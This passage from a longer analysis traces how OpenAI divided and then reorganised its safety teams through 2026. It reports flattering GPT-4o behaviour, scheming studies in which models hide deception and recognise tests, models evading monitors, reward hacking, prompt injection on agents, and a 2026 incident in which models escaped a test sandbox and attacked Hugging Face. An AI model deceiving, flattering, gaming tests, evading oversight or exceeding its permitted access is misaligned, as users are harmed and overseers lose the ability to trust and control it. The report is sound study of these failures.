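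The most likely account is that Superalignment was short of compute from early on, and that the crisis made the shortage worse by removing Sutskever, the only person who could argue with the executives as an equal. Leike then resigned, partly because of the shortage, and OpenAI took the opportunity to end a separate team it had never fully supplied. The crisis probably ended the team sooner. Whether it would otherwise have lasted until 2027 depends on whether Sutskever could have obtained the compute. If the shortage dates from the beginning, he had already had four months to try before the crisis.

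## Treating misalignment as a problem of future systems

When OpenAI closed Superalignment, it lost the only one of its three safety teams that worked mainly on misalignment. Even that team was concerned with future systems. In July 2023 Jan Leike told Filan that the team was researching "a problem that we don't have yet".

Misalignment also includes everyday faults, such as making up a fact or refusing a harmless request, and OpenAI never put off work on those. After ChatGPT became popular, other teams took over the practical work of Leike's old alignment team, and Leike estimated that more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, were doing it. Most of the old team's members joined Superalignment, according to AIwire. Safety Systems was also doing alignment work when it used rule-based rewards to teach models when to refuse.

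Superalignment focused on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the job was to distinguish an AI that truly wants to help from one that does something else when nobody is looking. GPT-4 did not worry him in this respect because it wasn't capable enough to hide malicious code from a programmer.

Preparedness had a small part in OpenAI's work on misalignment. In one sentence of the December 2023 framework, OpenAI said it would need "dependable evidence" that a model with "critical" abilities would not start a critical-level task unless someone explicitly told it to. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the document's focus on misuse "reasonable for now" but said OpenAI would eventually have to specify what evidence would be enough. Preparedness was also supposed to work on misalignment with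 Superalignment, but OpenAI disbanded Superalignment five months after publishing the framework.

The framework's sample tests mostly measured what a model could do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI put deception under persuasion and proposed a test in which it would instruct ChatGPT to insert backdoors into code and see whether employees ran the code. A model that never deceives anyone on its own initiative could still do this well. Even for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), the result OpenAI wanted was a model that "cannot" do it. Only the sentence about "critical" models addressed what a model tends to do. A less capable model could therefore mislead its users on its own initiative without breaking any rule in the framework.

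### The case for a separate team

OpenAI's reasons, in its July 2023 announcement and Leike's two interviews, amount to this argument:

1. Training from human feedback works only while people can judge a model's output, and eventually they won't be able to.
2. Finding a replacement will take years of research, so the work has to start before anyone needs the result.
3. Researchers who are also responsible for a product will spend their time on the product.
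4. OpenAI therefore needs a separate team that works on future systems and is not responsible for current ones.

Leike thought that people could still judge most of ChatGPT's work in 2023 because its tasks weren't very complex. He wanted a solution well before that changed. He didn't know how much time there was, but he chose four years as an ambitious deadline that the team might meet.

The history of practical alignment work is good evidence for the third premise. Turning ChatGPT into what Leike called "a really nice product" took several times as many people as the 20 or so who started Superalignment. If those 20 had also had to fix ChatGPT's faults, they would probably have had little time for anything else.

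Leike also worried about commercial pressure at release. He imagined a company with a system that could earn a billion dollars a week and that most people thought was probably aligned. A few experts were still worried, so the company waited a week while they ran more tests. The results were inconclusive, and the experts asked for another week. Leike wanted to become much better at measuring alignment before that happened.

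These premises justify giving researchers protected time and their own budget, but they do not show that misalignment exists only in future systems. Leike did not entirely treat it that way. He told Filan that the team should be able to help align GPT-5, and that this would show whether its research was useful.

### The case against

If misalignment develops gradually, early examples will appear in products. A team studying superintelligence may consider them too minor, while a product team may treat them as ordinary bugs. OpenAI had particular reason to expect such examples, since its leaders generally believed that AI would improve gradually.

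A team with a distant goal is also easier to cut. When Superalignment asked for chips, it had to cite a failure that nobody had seen, whereas Safety Systems could cite a jailbreak from last week. OpenAI routinely refused Superalignment's requests for compute and closed the team within a year. In February 2026 it disbanded another group, Mission Alignment, which Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* describes as an apparent successor. Two closures are weak evidence, and Superalignment's leaders had also fallen out with Sam Altman. Still, OpenAI would have found it harder to close the team in a few days if product launches had depended on it.

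Another risk is that useful findings never reach the products. OpenAI expected other teams to help scale up new alignment methods for deployment, but it did not say which teams would do this or what would make them adopt a method. Leike thought working inside OpenAI would help because he could work closely with the people responsible for its products.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy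 in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Human feedback tends to reward pleasing answers, a known weakness that Leike had described to Filan in 2023.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users. It had no launch test for flattery, although its written rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. It also had tests for deception and made-up facts, which it used mainly to track progress.

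This is strong evidence that misalignment can cause trouble long before superintelligence. OpenAI did not intend the behaviour, and no user had asked for it in order to cause harm. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an essay its author says was written furiously in an afternoon, counts the update as the first of three "warning shots" from OpenAI's alignment training.

The episode is weaker evidence for the premise that human feedback fails once people cannot judge the output, because people could judge this output. Expert testers had doubts before the launch, and OpenAI recognised the fault within days of it. The company gave too much weight to quick reactions, even though an answer that pleases someone at first can be bad for them if they get many like it.

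The episode does support the premise about product pressure, since good results with users outweighed the experts' doubts. It also supports the worry that findings won't reach products. Researchers at OpenAI were studying emotional reliance and models' tendency to mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Superalignment was not to blame, because OpenAI had closed it almost a year earlier and moved its researchers into other groups. Bringing researchers closer to products evidently wasn't enough. Someone also had to turn their findings into a test that could stop a launch, which OpenAI promised to do only after the update had failed.

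### The 2025 study of covert behaviour

In September 2025 OpenAI published a study of misalignment much closer to Superalignment's original subject, conducted with Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers could not observe a secret agenda directly, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and in models from Google and Anthropic.

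OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting, a method called deliberative alignment. The rules prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to report violations. If the model could not comply, it had to refuse and raise the problem openly. The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations containing more than 180 situations. Other researchers had built the evaluations separately from the training tasks, so a model could not do well just by repeating what it had practised.

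The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained. OpenAI also ran a test based on typical ChatGPT conversations, looking for deception such as claiming to have fixed a user's code when the model had not. The training reduced deception in this test from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests use different methods, so their results are not directly comparable, and OpenAI does not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller.

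One possible reason is that the models had become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the researchers will observe a rate of

$$10\% \times (1 - 0.20) = 8\%$$

If it later recognises 95% of them, they will observe

$$10\% \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.5\%$$

The model would look sixteen times better even though its behaviour outside tests had not changed. OpenAI found that its models became more aware of tests after the training, and that this awareness made covert actions less common. The effect probably accounts for only part of the improvement, but it makes the thirtyfold figure a poor guide to how the models behave in ordinary use.

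The study supports the view that misalignment develops gradually. OpenAI described seriously harmful scheming as "a future risk category" and said it had no evidence that its released models could suddenly start scheming in this way. But it was already finding simpler forms of deception in its products, and it expected the danger to grow as people gave models longer and more important tasks.

The study also suggests that human feedback can fail in a way the first premise does not cover. People may understand every answer and still be unable to tell whether a model has become honest or has learned to hide its dishonesty. OpenAI had raised this possibility in a footnote to its 2023 announcement, warning that models might become able to detect and undermine supervision during training. The 2025 researchers relied heavily on reading the models' written reasoning, and they thought the field was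 unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning people cannot read. This supports the second premise, because finding out why a method reduced bad behaviour in tests may take much longer than finding the method.

OpenAI had already added deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards to its Preparedness Framework as Research Categories in April 2025. The framework therefore covered deception by current models, though OpenAI did not set thresholds at which it would hold a model back.

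### Alignment results in 2026

OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in an exchange Mowshowitz quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

OpenAI reported that Astra, which it released that September, received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra was also less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data when using a browser or an office computer. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, run without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none, according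 to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

However, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Astra was less likely than Sol to mention its own misbehaviour in its reasoning, and it sometimes avoided detection in tests that instructed it to do so. This makes the comparison of flags less certain. If both models misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases by Sol but only 40 by Astra, Astra would have half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often.

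There are reasons to think much of the improvement was real. OpenAI saw the evasion largely when it had told Astra to evade its monitors, an instruction that ordinary coding tasks do not include. The test of permitted targets also depends less on a model's stated reasoning, since researchers can see what the model attacked. But OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that the model's awareness of tests limits what the tests can show. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* gave a less reassuring assessment, calling a smarter model that misbehaves less often but hides it better "exactly the scary combination".

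These results are evidence against leaving misalignment to a team concerned only with superintelligence. They also suggest that misalignment does not always get worse as models become more capable, because Astra was more capable than Sol but behaved better in most of the tests. OpenAI therefore has to measure misalignment again for each model.

In 2026, people giving feedback could still recognise and reduce much of the models' bad behaviour, sometimes with help from AI monitors. The models' reasoning has become less readable, which suggests that this may become harder. If it does, OpenAI will need the kind of long-term research that Superalignment was supposed to do.

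Another argument for such research comes from *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, in which Mowshowitz distinguishes between using a failure to find its underlying cause and patching each new failure as it appears. He writes that a company that keeps patching is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI based the test of permitted targets on a known failure, so Astra's perfect score could be the result of a successful patch. Astra's better behaviour in browsers and on office computers suggests a broader improvement, but doesn't rule out a patch. OpenAI itself considers lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. People responsible for the next launch have little time to look for underlying causes, which is a good reason to give that work to someone else.

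OpenAI was also slower to establish public reporting for misalignment than for misuse, which it was already disclosing in early 2024. In September 2026, after outside researchers revealed an incident involving its agents, the company said it was "past time" to set standards for reporting misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. It has since published a reporting framework with six initial reports. The 2023 division gave no team a clear duty to report such incidents, but this cannot explain the whole delay, since serious incidents were rarer at first.

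### Whether research for superintelligence helped current models

One possible defense of Superalignment is that research for superintelligence also produces methods for current models. Training from human feedback is an encouraging precedent. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and Leike told Filan that its success had made models more commercially valuable and encouraged laboratories to fund more alignment research.

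Superalignment's record gives this argument some support. Its researchers helped develop critic models that found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT's training data. OpenAI now uses reasoning models to find misaligned behaviour in real conversations that users did not notice. OpenAI says the method looks for signs in people's replies that the model failed to help them. This is close to the team's idea of using AI to help people supervise AI. OpenAI has also trained classifiers to read models' internal activity, which is similar to the team's plan to look for problems inside models.

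These methods resemble Superalignment's work but may not have come from it. Leike said in 2023 that DeepMind and Anthropic were also working on scalable oversight and interpretability, so OpenAI might have adopted similar methods without the team. The evidence for weak-to-strong generalization, the team's best-known line of research, still comes mostly from experiments.

The 2025 study drew mainly on work for current models. OpenAI modelled its rules against scheming on the Model Spec, which sets out how its current models should behave. Training a model to follow written rules is closer to the work of Safety Systems than to anything in the 2023 plan for superintelligence. Mowshowitz had expected that the best methods for an earlier problem would probably fail on a later one. This method did reduce an early form of the later problem, but nobody knows whether it would work on a much more capable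 model.

The record therefore supports a modest version of the defence. Some ideas intended for much stronger systems have proved useful on current ones, and researchers needed time away from product work to develop them. But if researchers can already use those ideas to find faults in ChatGPT, the faults are already a problem, and OpenAI should have been checking for them before each launch.

Safety Systems now does some of the work on misalignment. OpenAI's job notice *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a subteam that studies how and when unsafe behaviour and goals emerge during training. In another, *Researcher, Safety Oversight*, the company asks for someone to build monitors for misuse and misalignment.

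## Who was responsible for autonomous models and agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's three time horizons don't suit agents, because a single agent can fall under all of them. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. They use the example to show how many people might have prevented one mistake. If the agent were an OpenAI product in use, the mistake would be a matter for Safety Systems. The agent would also concern Preparedness, which had to measure how well models could act and acquire things unaided. Finally, the agent did something its user never intended. This is misalignment, which was Superalignment's main subject, although that team had far more capable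 systems in mind.

### The 2023 autonomy levels

Preparedness had the clearest claim to the subject, because model autonomy was one of the four risk categories in its December 2023 framework.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Takes single actions when someone explicitly tells it to | People can easily understand each step and its result |
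| **Medium** | Reliably completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, for example by renting a server, or completes clearly specified coding tasks in a simple codebase | The model can program and cope with some real-world errors |
| **High** | Completes open-ended, unfamiliar machine-learning tasks in a working codebase that would be a significant step towards improving itself | AI research would speed up immediately |
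| **Critical** | Survives and replicates outside the company with minimal instruction, gets past current security to copy itself out, or does AI research with no human help | People would find the model very hard to control, or it could start a runaway cycle of self-improvement |

These levels combine abilities that a model could have separately. Renting a server takes independence, while improving a training program takes research skill. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had set the "high" level too high. His objection matters because OpenAI could release any model rated "medium" or lower, including one that could acquire resources by itself.

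OpenAI gave two reasons for tracking autonomy. An autonomous model could help people carry out large-scale misuse that adapts to attempts to stop it. A model also needs autonomy before it can copy itself out of the company, improve itself or gather resources, and it might do those things without a malicious user.

In the framework's sample scorecard, safeguards reduce a model's autonomy rating from "medium" to "low". The model can buy server space and complete some freelance jobs without the safeguards, but fails at these tasks with them. Such safeguards would be sensible for a chatbot, but people buy an agent because it can chain actions together. OpenAI could not remove that ability without ruining the product, so it had to control how the agent used it.

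### Duties without a named team

The framework placed deception under persuasion and reward hacking under autonomy. Suppose an agent can't finish some code, alters the test so the code appears to work, and tells its user that the job is done. Altering the test is reward hacking, so it falls under autonomy, and the false report falls under persuasion. Preparedness covered both categories, but if the agent behaved this way with customers, the fault would also be Safety Systems' responsibility.

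OpenAI did not say which team would supply the evidence of alignment that it required for "critical" models, though it assigned protection against theft to Security.

Superalignment was the obvious choice for the job, but OpenAI closed it five months later. OpenAI may have assigned the job privately, and its omission from the document had little practical effect while OpenAI's models were far from "critical". The omission is not evidence that two teams fought over the work or that both refused it.

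### The paper on governing agents

OpenAI published the paper with the cheesecake example in December 2023, the same month as the framework. It has 16 authors and does not list their teams. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk to the OpenAI Forum, Shavit (2024) said that he had done all his work on the paper as a member of Policy Research, and that many of his co-authors came from that team. The event's host had presented the paper as work by Global Affairs, which Shavit had since joined. OpenAI's guidance on agents therefore came mainly from outside the three safety teams.

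Shavit and his co-authors treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the better it adapts to surprises, and the less supervision it needs. On this view, a chatbot becomes an agent gradually, so there is no obvious moment for one team to hand it to another. Shavit also said in his talk that the possible harms lie on a continuum from everyday mistakes to catastrophe.

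The paper proposes seven practices:

- testing an agent on the task it will do;
- requiring a person's approval for risky actions;
- giving the agent cautious default behaviour;
- showing users its actions and reasoning;
- having a second AI monitor it;
- making its actions traceable to someone;
- keeping the ability to stop it.

Testing is harder for an agent than for a chatbot because small errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is

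$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A company could test an agent on every kind of step, get excellent results, and still sell one that usually makes a mistake somewhere in a long task.

Shavit and colleagues divide responsibility among the developer of the model, the company that builds a product on it, and the user. In the cheesecake case, the developer could have made the model more reliable, the company could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to let the agent spend money. In his talk, Shavit warned that when everybody could have prevented a mistake, perhaps nobody feels responsible. He proposed agreeing in advance on what each party must do, so that people can later see who failed to do it.

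The same problem can arise inside a company that both develops a model and sells the agent built on it. The paper doesn't divide the seven practices among OpenAI's teams. It leaves out methods for aligning agents because they were changing too quickly, and a footnote points to OpenAI's Preparedness work for tests of dangerous abilities. These choices were reasonable for a paper addressed to a whole industry, but neither the paper nor the framework identifies which team had to monitor an agent for behaviour nobody had asked for.

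### Operator

In January 2025, OpenAI gave a limited group of users access to Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for tasks such as ordering groceries. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the product's dangers by who might be "misaligned". The user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a harmful mistake, or a website might contain instructions meant to hijack the agent (prompt injection).

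| Danger | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests** | Requests for illegal activity and illicit purchases | Operator refused 97% |
| **Mistakes** | 100 typical tasks, without safeguards | 13 errors, five of them irreversible to some degree or possibly severe |
| **Prompt injection** | 31 attacks that had worked on earlier versions | 23% worked, compared with 62% without safeguards |
| **Replication** | Renting a processor, running a language model and making money | Operator often rented the processor but failed the other two main tasks |

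One of the 13 errors was a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that reduction applied evenly to all 13 errors, about 13 tasks in every 1,000 would still go wrong.

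OpenAI rated Operator "low" for autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 definitions. Those describe a "low" model as limited to single steps, while Operator was a product for completing multi-step tasks. In the replication test, it registered with a cloud provider and started a powerful rented computer in 60% of attempts. The framework lists starting a rented server as an example of what a "medium" model can do. However, OpenAI's grading rule for "medium" required a model to score above 10% on all the main tasks, and Operator scored zero on two of them. The rating did not affect the release, since the rules also allowed OpenAI to release a "medium" model.

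Operator failed partly because it read text from pictures of the screen and so miscopied long strings of characters, such as passwords for other software. That made it a poor candidate for replication in January 2025, but a better way of handling text might have removed much of this obstacle.

The system card is less informative about who did the work. OpenAI drew its internal red team from Safety, Security and Product, and took advice from Legal, Security and Policy. It also hired outside testers in 20 countries. It thanked Safety Systems and about a dozen other groups in the acknowledgements, but not Preparedness. It did thank Tejal Patwardhan and Kevin Liu, two of the first people to join Preparedness, so the omission is only weak evidence that the team was not involved.

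### The split of April 2025

Three months later, OpenAI divided model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, while long-range autonomy and replication became research categories. OpenAI said that self-improvement was a distinct danger with its own tests, and that the other two were not yet understood well enough to track.

For a tracked category, OpenAI must measure a model's ability before each release the framework covers, and must have safeguards ready when the model reaches a threshold. For a research category, it promises to study how the harm could happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. Research categories have no High or Critical level that would by itself stop a release, but OpenAI listed a possible response for each category.

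| Category | Status | Particular duty or possible response |
|---|---|---|
| **AI self-improvement** | Tracked | Protect a High model against theft. Halt development of a Critical one until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| **Long-range autonomy**, carrying out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction | Research | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
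| **Sandbagging**, deliberately doing badly in a safety test | Research | Find a test that overcomes it, or assume the model is as capable as a cautious estimate allows |
| **Autonomous replication and adaptation** | Research | Turn it into a tracked category |
| **Undermining safeguards**, for example by deceiving the people or systems overseeing the model | Research | Show that the safeguards still work against a model that does this |

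A model is High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be if OpenAI, for several months, progressed fast enough to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024.

The revision also made the 2023 demand for evidence of alignment more specific. OpenAI listed five arguments that could show a misaligned model would not cause severe harm:

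- The model can't carry out the harm by itself.
- It has good values, even in unfamiliar situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems would catch it in time.
- It has no access to the tools it would need.

This is an improvement because researchers can test each argument, for example by checking whether a model gets past a deliberately weakened copy of the company's security controls. OpenAI again did not name the teams that would have to make the arguments.

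The argument that a model can't act alone has a weakness in its evidence, which comes from tests of long-range autonomy. OpenAI had made long-range autonomy a research category partly because it could not yet measure it properly.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) shows the new categories in use. ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a text terminal, which avoids some of the problems of reading from pictures. OpenAI again tested for prompt injection, mistakes and harmful requests. It then assessed the agent's capabilities in the three tracked categories, including whether the agent could reproduce coding work by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI restricted the terminal's network access, which would have made replication harder, but it did not publish a replication test like the one it had published for Operator, the weaker agent.

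The Safety Advisory Group judged ChatGPT agent's biological and chemical safeguards sufficient. Its members came from across the company, so it could consider an agent as both a product and a dangerous capability. But it reviewed evidence that others produced, and nobody had to give it a result on autonomous replication.

### A dispute over one clause

The difficulty of measuring autonomy led to a public dispute in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. A California law in force since January requires large AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

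OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it has both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of experts including the Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

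The framework's wording gives each side some support. Its description of the danger from a High cyber model refers to a model that could escape its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But its list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The Midas Project has the better reading of the requirement. OpenAI could probably have met it by writing a report arguing that the model was unable to act alone, which is one of the five accepted arguments, but OpenAI maintained that it did not need to make the case.

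OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. Nolan reported that California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during internal cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model responsible was a research model that the company used only internally. Its actions were misaligned with its assigned tasks. A major cause was reward hacking, as the models were looking for a way to cheat on the test.

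Under the 2023 division, Safety Systems would have had the weakest claim to this case, because the public had never used the main model. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, but OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards.

Superalignment's concern was AI systems too capable for people to supervise. The July 2026 failure looks more like that team's subject because the AI "went rogue", as Fatimah (2026) put it in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. But OpenAI was not monitoring the main model, and investigators could recognise the misbehaviour once they looked. Superalignment's research might have produced a better monitor, but the team was never responsible for running one on the company's experiments.

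Preparedness has the best claim to responsibility for this case. The main model was not on sale, its abilities fell under both cybersecurity and autonomy, and the team's job was to measure such abilities. The 2023 framework included a sample test of whether a model could break through any of the defences around its own weights. However, the case doesn't fit Aleksander Madry's description of the team's subject as "bad people doing bad things with AI", since no person had directed the attack.

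The incident also happened during the kind of measurement Preparedness was set up to make. Such tests run without the usual safeguards, so the most informative test can also be the most dangerous. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its first statement that it had deliberately left its product safeguards off. Shavit and colleagues had warned in 2023 that existing sandboxes, closed environments for running untrusted software, might fail to contain highly capable agents. The 2023 framework did not say who should supervise a model while Preparedness was testing it.

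In the same statement, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed a need for better alignment, stronger protections during tests and more monitoring of internal testing. Alignment researchers and Security could take on the first two. It was less clear who was responsible for monitoring. In February 2025 OpenAI had told governments that its platform safety teams monitored how models behaved "in production", meaning in products that customers use. It did not mention a team that did the same for models in training or testing.

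This gap is an inference, because OpenAI may have had internal assignments that it did not publish. A similar gap in August 2026 is also an inference. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI named research leaders on catastrophic risk for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, which are the three tracked categories. It did not mention a leader for long-range autonomy or replication, though one of the named leaders may cover them.

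The evidence of a failure to pass on information is firmer. OpenAI acknowledged that in late May an internal team had seen an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know about the channel or understand its importance. OpenAI did not name the team or describe a disagreement about whose job it was to act. The disputes OpenAI's employees have made public were about compute, security and honesty, not which team should handle agents.

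Assigning agents to Preparedness more clearly might not have been enough. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI had to assess a model partway through development only if its forecasts suggested a severe risk, and it had underestimated this one.

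## How the work was reassigned after May 2024

OpenAI continued all three kinds of safety work after it closed Superalignment, but by August 2026 it no longer divided the work by how far off the danger was. By then, everyone who had led one of the three teams in 2023 had left the company or changed roles, and one research executive oversaw the work.

| Work | Who led it | Position in August 2026 |
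|---|---|---|
| **Alignment of more capable models** | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike until May 2024, John Schulman until August 2024, later Mia Glaese | Part of the research organisation |
| **Catastrophic risk** | Aleksander Madry until July 2024, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela until spring 2025, Dylan Scandinaro from February to July 2026 | Separate leads for three subjects, reporting to Saachi Jain |
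| **Safety of released models** | Lilian Weng until November 2024, Johannes Heidecke until July 2026 | Led by Jain, who reported to Glaese |

### Alignment research after Superalignment

The Superalignment researchers joined OpenAI's wider research organisation in May 2024. Schulman, who had helped write the 2022 alignment plan, led alignment there for about three months before leaving the company, according to the April 2025 article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. By July 2026 Glaese was head of alignment and a vice-president of research.

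The move put alignment researchers closer to the people training new models, but far fewer of them remained. By late August 2024, only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still at OpenAI, Fortune reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that spring, described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" and did not think they were coordinated.

### Preparedness changes hands

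Madry ran Preparedness for about nine months. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI gave him a different research job in July 2024.

His successor, Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. He had not written code for 11 years and wanted to build things again. OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing the revised Preparedness Framework, which it published that April. The company had also just put "all governance" of its safety work under the Safety Advisory Group, a committee that Sandhini Agarwal then chaired, though Preparedness still evaluated models.

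The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* called Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, "Chief of Preparedness" that same month. If the title is right, one person was running the work on both released models and models still in development, 16 months after OpenAI had assigned them to separate teams in its public description. That would also explain why Heidecke's job included evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

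According to O'Brien's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness in February 2026. The team therefore seems to have gone about ten months without a full-time head. During that time OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High for biological and chemical risk. Somebody clearly did the testing, so the vacancy did not stop the work, but Preparedness had little chance to build authority inside the company when its leader kept changing.

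### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Two other groups worked on long-term questions, and neither was a replacement for Superalignment.

Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024 when he resigned (CNBC, *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*, 2024). In his farewell post, Brundage wrote that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. Fortune compared his trouble over publishing with an earlier case in which Sam Altman confronted Helen Toner, then a director, over a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

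The team's economic research went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Brundage did not say where the rest of the staff were going, so it is unclear who took over assessing OpenAI's own readiness for AGI. An economist can study how AGI would affect jobs, but is not an obvious choice to warn the chief executive if the company is unprepared.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team, left soon after it closed. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* described her as the latest of several senior safety researchers to leave. In 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit about the new directors' lack of safety experience. The press summary that dated Superalignment's closure to late 2024 may have confused it with AGI Readiness, which closed then.

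Mission Alignment lasted longer, from September 2024 to February 2026. Ropek (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that OpenAI confirmed it had given the members other roles and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Ropek also quotes OpenAI's description of the team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". When Altman created the leader's post, he described a job that ran across the whole company and included its culture, although OpenAI's description of the team sounds like technical research.

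Gizmodo treated Mission Alignment as Superalignment's apparent successor, and the names are similar. If Altman's description was accurate, OpenAI lost less alignment research by closing Mission Alignment than the headlines suggested. It lost a group whose job was to ask whether the company as a whole was still serving its mission. Achiam resigned in July 2026, after nine years at OpenAI.

### July 2026

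Heidecke told staff that he was leaving in the same week as Achiam. Zeff (2026) reported the news and a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (WIRED, 10 July). OpenAI's safety teams would now report to Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems under her.

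Heidecke's departure followed the reorganisation, which doesn't prove that he left because of it.

OpenAI had taken a similar approach in December 2020. After Dario Amodei and his colleagues left, it put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, with the stated aim of integrating that work with safety. The three teams of 2023 were the exception to this approach, and all three existed together for less than a year.

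Chen's reason for the change was the faster pace of training and releases. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 that week and had reported that the model showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour. This behaviour could support arguments for or against the change. Faults that arise in training are easier to fix from inside research, but a company that launches a model with known faults could benefit from a safety chief who isn't also responsible for research.

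In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited another WIRED report of a "messy reorganization" among the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models. Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, had also left in July.

### Whether Preparedness still existed

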